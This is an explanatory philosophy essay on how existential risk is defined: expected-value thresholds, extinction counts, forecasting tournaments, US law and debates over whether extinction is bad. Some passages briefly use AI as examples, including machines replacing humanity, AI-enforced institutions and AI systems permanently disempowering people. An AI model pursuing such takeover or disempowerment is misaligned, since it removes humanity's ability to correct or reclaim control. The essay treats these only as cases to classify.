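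Other people evaluating the same takeover might agree about all the probabilities and about how good the free future would be, but disagree about how good life would be under the regime. The regime might keep everyone healthy and fairly happy but allow no politics, no dissent and no choice of career.

| Value of the future under the regime | Expected value after the takeover | Change from 80 | Existential catastrophe if α is 50%? | If α is 90%? |
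| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.99 | Falls by 97.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 20.8 | Falls by 74% | Yes | No |
| 60 | 60.4 | Falls by 24.5% | No | No |
| 90 | 90.1 | Rises by 12.6% | No | No |

Someone who cares mostly about health and happiness might rate this future at 60 and conclude that the takeover was bad but not existential. A loyal supporter of the regime might rate it at 90 and think that humanity's prospects had improved. Both have used the formula correctly. It is compatible with either set of values, but applying it requires choosing some, and the verdict depends on that choice.

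Small differences in how people rate life under the regime can matter as well. If the regime later finds the escape route and closes it, someone who rates life under the regime at 0 will see the expected value fall from 1 to 0. This is the second existential catastrophe that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe. Someone who rates life under the regime at 1 will see a fall from 1.99 to 1, which is just under 50%, so for her the loss narrowly fails to count as an existential catastrophe at either level of α.

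### Do Ord's examples bring the old values back?

Cremer and Kemp agree that the later definitions are "value-agnostic" in theory, but they think the old values return in practice. They say that the last chapter of *The Precipice* admiringly describes a transhumanist expansion into space. Ord also counts an unrecovered collapse of civilisation, meaning a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. They complain that he does not explain why farming, or other things we associate with civilisation such as cities and writing, would make humanity more likely to fulfil its potential. Someone who values virtue, freedom or equality might not think a future without industry was so terrible.

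The natural reply is that a definition does not depend on the examples given with it. If a cookbook defines a good dinner as one that the guests enjoy but contains only meat recipes, a vegetarian can still accept the definition. In the same way, a primitivist can agree with Ord that losing our potential would be a catastrophe but deny that a return to hunting and gathering would lose it. She could not accept Bostrom's classes in this way, because her ideal world automatically fails his test.

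This reply works for the wording of the definition, but it is less convincing about the research, because researchers have to decide which outcomes to study and count. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, which Cremer and Kemp point out journalists repeatedly mistake for the chance of extinction. Although his definition may leave the values open, his estimate depends on which outcomes he includes. A primitivist who agreed with him about how likely every disaster was would still reach a different total.

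Cremer and Kemp even see an advantage in Bostrom's approach, because he states his transhumanist commitments openly and readers who disagree know what they are rejecting. With an abstract definition, researchers can bring values into the analysis without noticing. Cremer and Kemp also complain that nobody has said how large or how likely a loss must be before it counts. Greaves partly answers this with α, although her choice between 50% and 90% changes the second row of the table.

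Researchers could deal with much of this by publishing their ratings along with their conclusions. If Ord's estimate came with a list of outcomes, each with its own probability, the primitivist could cross out the outcomes she did not mind and add up the probabilities of the rest.

### A yes-or-no category for a matter of degree

All these definitions sort events into existential catastrophes and everything else. But the value of the future can vary by degrees, so a small change in someone's rating in the table can change whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. This matters if the category guides what people do. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, for example, only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe matters, not how good the future is otherwise.

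*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a hypothetical case to show how this can go wrong. In this case, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control. This would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

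If civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. The government adds 1 by making people safer but subtracts 5 by making society worse. Under maxipok, it is still the better choice, because a loss of a few per cent is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares less about diversity and more about order might put the loss at 0.5%. The expected value with the government would then be 99.5, and maxipok would lead to the right choice.

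The paper quotes Bostrom's view that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. If many plausible futures lie in between, he says, the concept will be "a less useful tool". *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three reasons to think that almost no plausible futures lie in between.

One view is that any society good enough to survive will gradually discover what is best and do it. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

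Value might also have a fairly low ceiling, as on the bounded view, so that almost any decent future would be close to the best possible. But a world of extreme suffering seems to get much worse as it gets larger, even if a happy world does not get much better, so value could still vary enormously among bad futures.

Finally, the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use, which would seem to make every future except the best nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on whether the best use is that much better, but argues that there would still be futures of intermediate value. Different groups might divide up space, and if a third of them used their share in the best way, humanity would achieve about a third of the possible value.

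Whether a yes-or-no category is adequate depends partly on whether value has a ceiling and how much better the best things are than the merely good ones. These are contested questions about what is good.

In a related argument, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of its future if it does. "Surviving" here means avoiding a near-total loss of value, so a world controlled by valueless machines does not count as survival, even if some humans are still alive. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says that people often use "existential catastrophe" in practice to mean such a near-total loss. That is a stricter standard than Greaves's formula with α at 50%.

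For illustration, he assumes an 80% chance that we survive and a future that, if we do, is 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

The 10% is a judgement about value, and MacAskill says that even a future most people would call utopia might achieve only a small part of what is possible. Someone who thinks a peaceful and prosperous Earth achieves 95% of what is possible will get the opposite result. For her, making survival certain adds 19% and perfecting the future adds only 4%. MacAskill also admits that it is much less clear how to improve the future than how to protect it, and he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

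Defenders of maxipok could say that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. The Forethought paper disagrees, because AI might enforce laws or institutions indefinitely, and the first groups to claim distant star systems might keep them forever. It proposes that people who care about the long-term future should give attention to any event where our decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

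Several readers defended maxipok in replies to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on a forum for effective altruists. One argued that because a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, we should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and that a few bad cases are not enough to discredit it. The same reader thought that most permanent changes for the worse would leave humanity with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Those changes would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and few outcomes would fall in the middle.

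Another reader thought that maxipok is easier for people to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might promise not to do anything that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. This is an advantage of a crude category, because governments that want very different futures can all see that a pandemic that killed everyone would be a disaster. They would have to agree on how much cultural diversity is worth before they could decide that a world government would make civilisation 5% worse.

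## Can existential risk be defined without any value judgement?

Existential risk can be defined as the risk of human extinction alone, and American law contains such a definition. Its advantage is that people who disagree about what makes a future good could still agree on whether anyone is left alive. But whoever writes the definition still has to decide when extinction comes too early and who counts as human. The definition also leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, which many people would consider about as bad as extinction.

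### Premature for whom?

The simplest candidate defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Biologists could apply it to us just as they apply the word "extinct" to the dodo. Greaves's preferred version, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", is also purely descriptive by her standard.

The word "premature" can be descriptive. Doctors call a birth premature if it happens before 37 weeks of pregnancy, which anyone can check from the dates. There is no such convention for humanity, which has no natural lifespan, as Cremer and Kemp remark.

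Greaves says that extinction would not be a catastrophe if humanity had lasted as long as the laws of thermodynamics allow. If any earlier extinction is premature, then a civilisation that flourishes for a trillion years and peacefully decides to end still dies out prematurely. Bostrom uses technological maturity as the cut-off, so if that civilisation was technologically mature, its end was not premature. We could also pick a date, such as the year 2200 or the year 1,000,000. Each version is descriptive once we have chosen it, but to choose between them we need some idea of how long humanity's future ought to be.

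The rest of Greaves's wording also depends on what she thinks matters. She leaves out "on Earth" because people who live equally well on other planets have lost nothing important. She includes "Earth-originating" because our extinction would be just as great a loss if aliens were thriving in a distant galaxy. She uses "sentient" and "intelligent" because she thinks these qualities make humans special. We have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and only we have developed technology that allows huge increases in population and living standards. Someone who thinks humans are special because God made them in his image would probably choose different words.

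The wording of Greaves's definition doesn't always fit her reasons for choosing it. Suppose intelligent but non-sentient machines replace us and fill the galaxy with billions of contented dogs, which are sentient but not intelligent in the relevant sense. Life from Earth that is both intelligent and sentient has died out, so by the definition this is an existential catastrophe. But Greaves says in a note that a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be one if the AI creates large numbers of beings with high welfare. Readers who think dogs are a poor substitute for people may prefer to follow the definition here rather than her note.

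A descriptive definition can also be hard to apply. Whether a machine is conscious is a question of fact, but there is no generally accepted test for it. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about whether humanity's replacement by machines counts as extinction.

### Counting survivors

Forecasters need questions that somebody can eventually settle. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this by using numerical definitions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the essay *The Extinction Tournament*, a "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall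 in population to below 5,000.

These thresholds are descriptive, but they sometimes draw distinctions that hardly anyone would care about. By the tournament's standard, a plague that leaves 4,900 healthy people who go on to rebuild civilisation has driven humanity extinct, while one that leaves 6,000 people who can never rebuild has not, unless their numbers later fall below 5,000.

Something like the first case may already have happened. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, a reader suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba volcano as a near-catastrophe, saying that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. Scientists disagree about how much damage the eruption did. If the reader is right, the total population may have been below 5,000, which would count as extinction by this standard even though we are descended from the survivors.

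The five-year limit also affects which disasters count. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. A disaster that killed 9% of the remaining population every five years would kill about 61% of people in fifty years without ever counting as a catastrophe.

The two thresholds also produced very different estimates. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

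| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts on particular risks | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters (people with a good record of short-term forecasts) | 9% | 1% |

Neither column gives the probability of a permanent dictatorship, or of a collapse that leaves a few million people unable to rebuild. So despite the tournament's name, these figures are not estimates of existential risk as Bostrom or Ord defines it.

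Still, the numerical definitions made the results easier to interpret. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Both groups were forecasting the same events, so they cannot have disagreed just because they had different ideas about which futures would be good. If the organisers had asked about the loss of humanity's potential, that explanation would have been much harder to rule out.

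Some surveys of AI researchers ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Including disempowerment covers cases where machines take control but leave people alive, which a question about extinction alone would miss. But suppose AI systems govern so well that everyone is healthier and freer, although nobody can ever take back control. One researcher might call this permanent disempowerment, while another might call it better administration. A combined estimate also doesn't separate the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment.

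### The American law

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Pielke explains in *Global Existential Risks* that the act required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of these risks, which the department has since published. The act requires a new report every ten years.

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". An earlier amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) defined it as "the risk of human extinction". Neither definition requires the extinction to be premature or specifies whether our successors count as human. Taken literally, the law's definition includes the risk that the Sun will one day make Earth too hot for life, and perhaps also the risk that humans will slowly evolve into something else. Officials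 are unlikely to read it this way, but only because they share an unwritten view about which extinctions are worth worrying about.

The definition of global catastrophic risk openly involves a value judgement. It covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". If every country gave up industrial farming, people would disagree about whether civilisation had been set back or had improved.

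The law also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", and gives examples such as nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts and accidents with emerging technologies. A threat qualifies if it may cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significantly harm civilisation. The definition does not mention extinction. An earlier text in the U.S. Congress did, but legislators removed that passage. A long failure of the electricity grid could therefore qualify even if it had no chance of killing everyone.

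### Six scenarios under five definitions

To see what difference the choice of definition makes, we can apply several definitions to the same scenarios:

- **Sudden extinction:** a virus kills everyone next year, and nothing like us ever evolves again.
- **Flourishing machines:** people gradually stop having children, and conscious machines take our place. There are at least as many of them as there would have been of our descendants, and they are just as happy.
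- **Unconscious machines:** this is the same, except that the machines feel nothing and never create anything that does.
- **World dictatorship:** a cruel regime takes over, bans new technology and rules until Earth becomes uninhabitable.
- **Contented society:** a billion people at a time live well on Earth and freely choose not to develop their technology much further, although they could have settled space.
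- **War and recovery:** a nuclear war kills 99% of people, but the survivors rebuild and humanity's prospects become as good as before.

The table uses the classes in Bostrom's papers as well as his one-sentence definitions. The last column uses Greaves's expected-value formula together with totalism.

| Scenario | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom's 2002 definition | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Ord's 2020 definition | Expected value under totalism |
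| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flourishing machines | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on what our potential is | No |
| Unconscious machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| World dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Contented society | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on what our potential is | Yes |
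| War and recovery | No | No | No | No | Not if recovery was likely |

All five definitions count sudden extinction as an existential catastrophe. However, Bostrom's 2002 definition and the expected-value definition do so only on the assumption that life is worth living. If the future would contain more misery than happiness, extinction would not reduce its expected value.

The flourishing machines are a catastrophe under the first definition because it is about a biological species. Bostrom's definitions are about intelligent life that originated on Earth, which can presumably include machines. We might still call their future flawed if we thought it lacked something essential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord does not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens* either. But someone who thinks our potential lies in human families and culture could accept his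 definition and still count the loss of those things as a catastrophe, whereas a totalist would think the machines' happiness fully replaces ours.

None of these answers would have to change if the machines had killed us instead of waiting for us to die out, so the Problem of Bad Extinction arises here too.

All five definitions also count the unconscious machines, but for different reasons. The first counts them because no humans are left, so it treats happy and unconscious machines alike. Bostrom's 2013 definition distinguishes the two, since he gives a world of unconscious machines as an example of a flawed realisation.

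The first definition excludes both the world dictatorship and the contented society, since people survive in both. Someone who admires the contented society will see its exclusion as an advantage, but a definition based only on extinction cannot exclude it without also excluding the dictatorship.

A totalist has the opposite problem, because she counts both the dictatorship and the contented society as existential catastrophes for the same reason. In the earlier comparison, a future on Earth contains 10¹⁶ lives and a future in space contains 10³². If humanity had even a one in a million chance of the future in space, the expected number of lives was about 10²⁶. Staying on Earth loses almost all of those expected lives, however well or badly people live there. She will think the dictatorship is worse than the contented society, but the difference is minute compared with what both have lost.

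The war kills almost everyone, yet four of the definitions exclude it because humanity recovers. Under the expected-value definition, whether it counts depends on what people could reasonably expect at the time. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the war, and the survivors have a 90% chance of full recovery but otherwise die out. The expected value falls only to 90, so the war is not an existential catastrophe. If their chance is 30%, the expected value falls to 30, and the war counts if the threshold is a loss of 50%. It still counted at the time even if the survivors later recover fully.

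Cremer and Kemp think nobody can make such forecasts reliably. They doubt that researchers can tell which disasters would permanently change humanity's course, since economists struggle to predict national income a year ahead. Counting deaths avoids this difficulty. The war qualifies as a catastrophe by the tournament's standard, whatever happens to the survivors.

Some people object that a dictatorship should not count as "existential" because nothing ceases to exist. Greaves has some sympathy with this, but she says it is only a reason to choose another word. Researchers who worry about dictatorships as well as extinction still need a term that covers both, and that term needs a definition.

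### Would a descriptive definition help?

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that scientists, who often discourage openly evaluative language, might find it easier to discuss existential risk if the definition contained none. Another is that descriptive and evaluative definitions work differently when people disagree about values.

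She is not convinced by either point. People with different values will disagree either about which events count or about how bad they are, and she thinks neither disagreement is clearly better for discussion. She also thinks science can work with an evaluative concept. The concept can help researchers decide which events deserve attention, and they can then study each event in more neutral terms. A political scientist could estimate how long a regime with advanced AI would last, for example, without first deciding how much value the world would lose.

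Greaves does see a use for some descriptive content. We can replace part of an evaluative definition with a description that we think covers the important cases. For instance, instead of "a dictatorship that ruins humanity's future", we could write "one organisation controls every government for at least 10,000 years". This is much easier to check. But someone who would welcome a world government will find it too broad, and someone who thinks a regime could ruin the future in a century will find it too narrow. Greaves says that whoever writes the description relies on their own values and beliefs about the world, so others may think it is far from the original definition.

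Such replacements usually make a definition narrower. Greaves accepts this when she requires the loss to be permanent. She says we have to weigh how informative a definition is against how simple it is and how many cases it covers. A forecaster can reasonably choose a number she can check, even if a philosopher would find it too crude.

Torres also thinks the best definition depends on the context, but prefers the plainer one, "human extinction or civilizational collapse", for the public. For establishing the subject as a serious academic field, Torres thinks the best definition may be a significant loss of expected value. The academic recommendation seems doubtful if scientists are wary of evaluative language, because "expected value" sounds technical but can't be applied until somebody decides what is valuable.

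### Studying risks apart from their ethics

Cremer and Kemp want to divide the subject rather than find one definition for all of it. They propose four areas of study:

1. **Extinction ethics** asks how good or bad human extinction would be.
2. **Existential ethics** asks which forms of society are good, now and in the distant future.
3. **Catastrophic risks** covers what could cause a global catastrophe and how likely it is.
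4. **Extinction risks** covers what could make human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

Philosophers could keep arguing about the first two while scientists worked on the others. In existential ethics, Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most theories of value would reject, since this should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. The list would presumably include the world dictatorship but not the contented society.

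They also want to focus on *Homo sapiens* instead of all intelligent life from Earth, because scientists can study our species empirically and ask living people what sort of future they want, but can do neither with posthumans. This is a sensible choice for a research programme, but it is not neutral between someone who wants humans to stay as they are and someone who would be glad to see conscious machines succeed us.

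Cremer and Kemp also think researchers should ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes. They think it is naive to ask whether climate change "is an existential risk", as if it had to kill everyone by itself. To take made-up figures, suppose climate change raises the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 14%, and a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Climate change then adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction by this route alone. People can dispute estimates like these without discussing what the future ought to contain.

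Some researchers already work in roughly this way. The review *Extinction of the human species* quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition but covers only the scenarios that relate to extinction, leaving aside permanent collapses and what it calls "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". However, it says it may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, so a reader who remembers only its conclusions could easily apply them to the dystopias too.

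Cremer and Kemp say that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and they do not claim that the separation can be complete. They say researchers will need some ethical debate to decide whether a protective measure is proportionate or too dangerous. Their example is the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers as a defence against dangerous inventions.

Suppose such a system would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 3% to 1%, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 5%. A study that covered only extinction would show an improvement. But assuming nothing else is at stake, the system does more good than harm only if the dictatorship would be less than half as bad as extinction, and deciding whether it would be requires a value judgement.

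## What becomes of the concept if extinction is not bad?

The surveillance example relied on the assumption that human extinction would be terrible. Some philosophers think a painless extinction would do no harm, and a few think it would be an improvement. Mogensen, who wrote the chapter "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?" in the Oxford collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), says elsewhere that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether humanity's survival is morally desirable. Mantella (2026) questions why philosophers so often treat extinction as the "ultimate evil", and prefers a perspective closer to the pain of people living now.

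### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, roughly as one might separate dying from being dead. Someone may dread a painful death without minding that she will no longer exist afterwards. If a pandemic killed everyone, going extinct would involve 8 billion deaths and a great deal of pain. Being extinct would hurt nobody, but there would be no more music, science or children.

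Almost everyone in this debate agrees that going extinct would be bad if people suffered or died early. They disagree about whether being extinct would add to that harm. It would on the further-loss views described earlier, but not on equivalence views. Torres calls people who think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist "pro-extinctionists", though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about.

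To find out what someone thinks about humanity being extinct, we need a case in which going extinct harms nobody. In one such case, which we can call the quiet ending, everyone freely decides over the next few decades not to have children. Machines grow the food and nurse the old, and the last people live close together so that nobody is lonely. The last person dies in her sleep at 95.

Extinction without hardship is an artificial case. Mary Shelley's last man is wretched largely because he is alone, and a real population with no young people would run short of nurses long before it died out. But removing the hardship lets us judge the absence of later generations by itself. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

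### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will end at some point whatever we do. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter exactly when this happens. If humanity ends quietly in 120 years rather than in a million, many generations will never exist, but on his view this does not make the universe worse.

People want successors who will remember them and continue their work. He thinks this wish can be a central part of a good life, so he does not conclude that we should stop caring about extinction. But the wish belongs to particular people, like the desire for a child, and other considerations can outweigh it. A couple who know their child would suffer terribly should not have one just to leave something of themselves behind.

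In practice, this might lead to almost as much concern for survival as totalism does. We have a reason to want a next generation, and each later generation will have the same reason to want another, as long as people keep wanting successors. This reason no longer applies in the quiet ending, because people have stopped wanting successors.

In *Unfinished Business*, Jonathan Knutzen develops a reply that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett first suggested. If humanity died out soon, it would leave important tasks undone. A novelist who dies with one chapter left to write loses something she would not have lost had she died after finishing the book. On this view, extinction in 120 years could be much worse than extinction in a million years, even if the extra lives had no value in themselves.

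This is a good reply to the claim that timing is irrelevant, but it does not give us a reason to want humanity to last as long as possible. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) also objects that if a view values something besides the welfare of future people, the two will sometimes conflict, and the view cannot plausibly settle the conflict. For instance, if completing physics took ten generations of miserable work, we would have to decide how much misery completing it was worth. The philosopher Owen Clifton points out in an abstract published by Queen's University that failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if we lose a utopia but not if we lose a dystopia. So how long humanity lasts may matter less than what it does in that time.

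These disagreements affect what counts as "premature", a term in both Bostrom's 2013 definition and Greaves's extinction-based one. If Lenman is right, extinction is never premature from an impersonal point of view. If Knutzen is right, it is premature until humanity has finished its business, and we need to know what that business is. Bostrom's cut-off, technological maturity, would be right only if that business were technological, but a civilisation could reach that stage without achieving peace.

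### Who could object?

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives another reason not to worry about the people who would never be born. On this theory, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. A factory owner may not poison a river, because people who drink from it can reasonably reject any principle that would let him.

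Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies this theory to four possible objections to extinction:

1. Millions of possible people would never exist.
2. There would be no more rational beings and no civilisation.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. They would also suffer psychological trauma.

She accepts only the third and fourth. People who never exist have no interests that a principle could damage, so nobody suffers the first loss, and civilisation is not a person who could reject a principle. On her view, a pandemic that kills everyone is therefore a terrible wrong, but the quiet ending wrongs nobody.

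Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that letting humanity die out does wrong our forebears. Many of them gave "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, and our extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. For example, a woman might have gone hungry during a famine so that her village would have seed to plant in spring. If her descendants later choose to have no children, they end what she was trying to protect.

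This reply is useful because it starts from the premise that a wrong must be a wrong to someone. But I doubt it is strong enough to show that the quiet ending is wrong.

The woman's sacrifice did save her village, and she may never have cared whether humanity lasted another million years. People have also died for empires and religions that their descendants reasonably gave up. A debt to the dead gives the living a reason to think carefully before choosing extinction, but it is hard to see why it should stop them if the choice is unanimous.

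Other critics say that contractualism could give possible people a claim to come into existence, rather than ignore them. That would make the quiet ending wrong, but a couple who stopped at two children would also have to justify their choice to the possible third child.

A contractualist can use a definition based on premature extinction, since it only describes what happens. She will find the definition based on expected value harder to use, because her theory is about what people can justify to one another and includes no measure of how much a future is worth.

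### The harm of coming into existence

The philosopher David Benatar goes further than Lenman and Finneron-Burns. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people who are glad to be alive. He compares a person's existence with her never existing:

| | She exists | She never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good |
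| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad |

Never existing has an advantage in the first row and no disadvantage in the second, so Benatar concludes that it is always better. By this reasoning, even a blissful life with a single pinprick would slightly harm the person who lived it.

His main evidence is that the table explains other things we believe. Most of us think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly, but not wrong to decide against having a happy one. We also feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

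The best objection is that Benatar judges pain and pleasure by different standards. Nobody on the empty island enjoys the absence of pain. If its absence is good anyway, the absence of pleasure should be bad even though nobody misses it. If an absence matters only when it affects someone, neither absence matters. We can also explain our feelings about the island without his table, because there is nobody there to feel sorry for.

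Benatar also argues, without relying on the table, that our lives contain much more suffering than we notice. But this argument requires him to overrule most people's judgement of their own lives, and he needs very good evidence for that.

He opposes killing people to bring about extinction, and accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Even then, he worries that the last generation might be so miserable that creating some new people would be justifiable, so that the population could shrink in stages. The quiet ending avoids this problem and is close to his ideal.

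### Suffering that happiness cannot outweigh

Someone can think that most lives are worth living and still believe that the suffering in the others matters more. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this suggests negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to minimise suffering. The surest way to do that would be to end all sentient life at once, and many philosophers think this implication is enough to refute the view.

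Knutsson thinks this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, because similar arguments count against that too. For example, if we could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, total happiness would rise. In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that many of the usual counterexamples have such counterparts, but offers a new counterexample that he thinks has none. Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that it has one too, and that the counterpart is worse. Even if Vinding is right, his reply shows only that the two theories share a problem, and doesn't make killing everyone any more acceptable.

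Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines a less extreme view, on which happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering but not the very worst. He shows that it follows from assumptions many people would accept. Suppose that a "tortured" life is one of extreme agony and a "lousy" life is only just not worth living. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say 10 billion, would be worse than any number of lousy lives.
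2. It follows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a million lousy ones. We could then replace the tortured lives one at a time, and 10 billion of them would be no worse than 10¹⁶ lousy lives, which contradicts the first step.
3. However many happy lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lousy lives.
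4. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives. So we also make the world worse if we add one tortured life along with the happy ones.

Having no more people would therefore be better than having trillions of wonderful lives and one life of sufficiently extreme agony.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion, and he doubts one popular reason for accepting it. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Readers tend to sympathise with those who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child, not because her pain outweighs everyone else's happiness. He would not have the same reaction if she lived in a distant country and the city had not caused her misery but could end it only by giving up all its happiness.

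We can avoid the conclusion by rejecting a premise, but each choice has a drawback. If we reject the first step, we have to say that enough lives that are almost worth living would be worse than 10 billion lives of agony. If we reject the third, we have to say that some lives are so good that they justify creating any number of lousy ones. We could also say that some populations cannot be compared, but Mogensen shows that a weaker version of the conclusion would still follow, in which enough tortured lives outweigh any amount of happiness.

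He considers the apparent support for extinction the view's biggest drawback, though a smaller one than for negative utilitarianism. We might set the threshold for a tortured life so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. The view is also only an axiology, so it does not tell us what to do, and we may have other reasons to preserve humanity, such as those Frick and Scheffler give.

If we do accept it, a bigger future becomes more dangerous, because a civilisation that fills the galaxy is more likely to include at least one tortured life than one that stays on Earth. We might then have most reason to fear expansion into space, the future a totalist likes best.

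### Harm to animals

Greaves mentions that some people would welcome early extinction even as total utilitarians, because of what humans do to other species. She cites Benatar and the philosopher Todd May. In his 2018 newspaper essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, May argues that extinction would be a tragedy because it would end art, science and much else that only humans can create or appreciate. He argues that it might also make the world better, because humans raise vast numbers of animals in miserable conditions and destroy the habitats of many others. He does not think anyone now alive should die for this reason.

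May's argument depends much more on predictions than Benatar's does. The balance could change if people stopped factory farming next century, and could get much worse if they took it to other planets. Humans may also be the only animals who could ever reduce disease and starvation in the wild, so the quiet ending would empty the farms but might also remove any chance of that help.

The table sets out how the different positions judge the quiet ending.

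| Position | Is being extinct bad? | The quiet ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sidgwick's utilitarianism | Yes, enormously | The greatest of crimes |
| Lenman | Not from an impersonal point of view | No loss, if nobody still wants successors |
| Finneron-Burns | Not in a way that makes extinction wrong | Permissible |
| Benatar | No, it is better than continuing | Welcome |
| Some suffering cannot be outweighed | No, if any future life would be bad enough | Probably an improvement |
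| Harm to animals | No, if humans would go on doing more harm than good | An improvement, unless we mend our ways |

### Which definition can dissenters share?

Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, Benatar and Sidgwick would have to agree on whether the quiet ending is for the best before they could classify it, because the definition excludes extinctions that really are for the best. Bostrom's 2013 definition counts every extinction before technological maturity, good or bad, so they could classify the ending without settling that disagreement.

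The 2013 treatment therefore gives them a better shared vocabulary, but Benatar has to call extinction a catastrophe even though he hopes for it. Anyone who hears him say so without knowing the definition will misunderstand him. They can easily avoid this problem by saying "extinction" instead.

The expected-value definition causes more trouble. Under Greaves's formula, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than, say, 90% of the amount that painless extinction would. Suppose someone expects so much suffering that they value the future at −10 and extinction at 0. Extinction then "reduces" value by −10, so the threshold is −9. An event that changes nothing reduces value by 0, which is more than −9, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. So does a reform that improves the future from −10 to −5. Extinction does not count, because −10 is below the threshold.

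People who do not think extinction would be enormously bad therefore need the other benchmark Greaves mentions. For those worried about animals, she suggests using only the value of human lives. Suppose future human lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is worth −150, for a total of −50. The benchmark is then 100, and an event must lower the total by more than 90 to count as an existential catastrophe. A cruel dictatorship that cuts the value of human lives to 5 and treats animals no better would count, because it lowers the total by 95, to −145. Extinction would not count, because it raises the total to 0.

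This solution would not help Benatar, who thinks human lives are harms too. He could use a fixed amount of suffering as his benchmark instead. Many people with suffering-focused views already speak of "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

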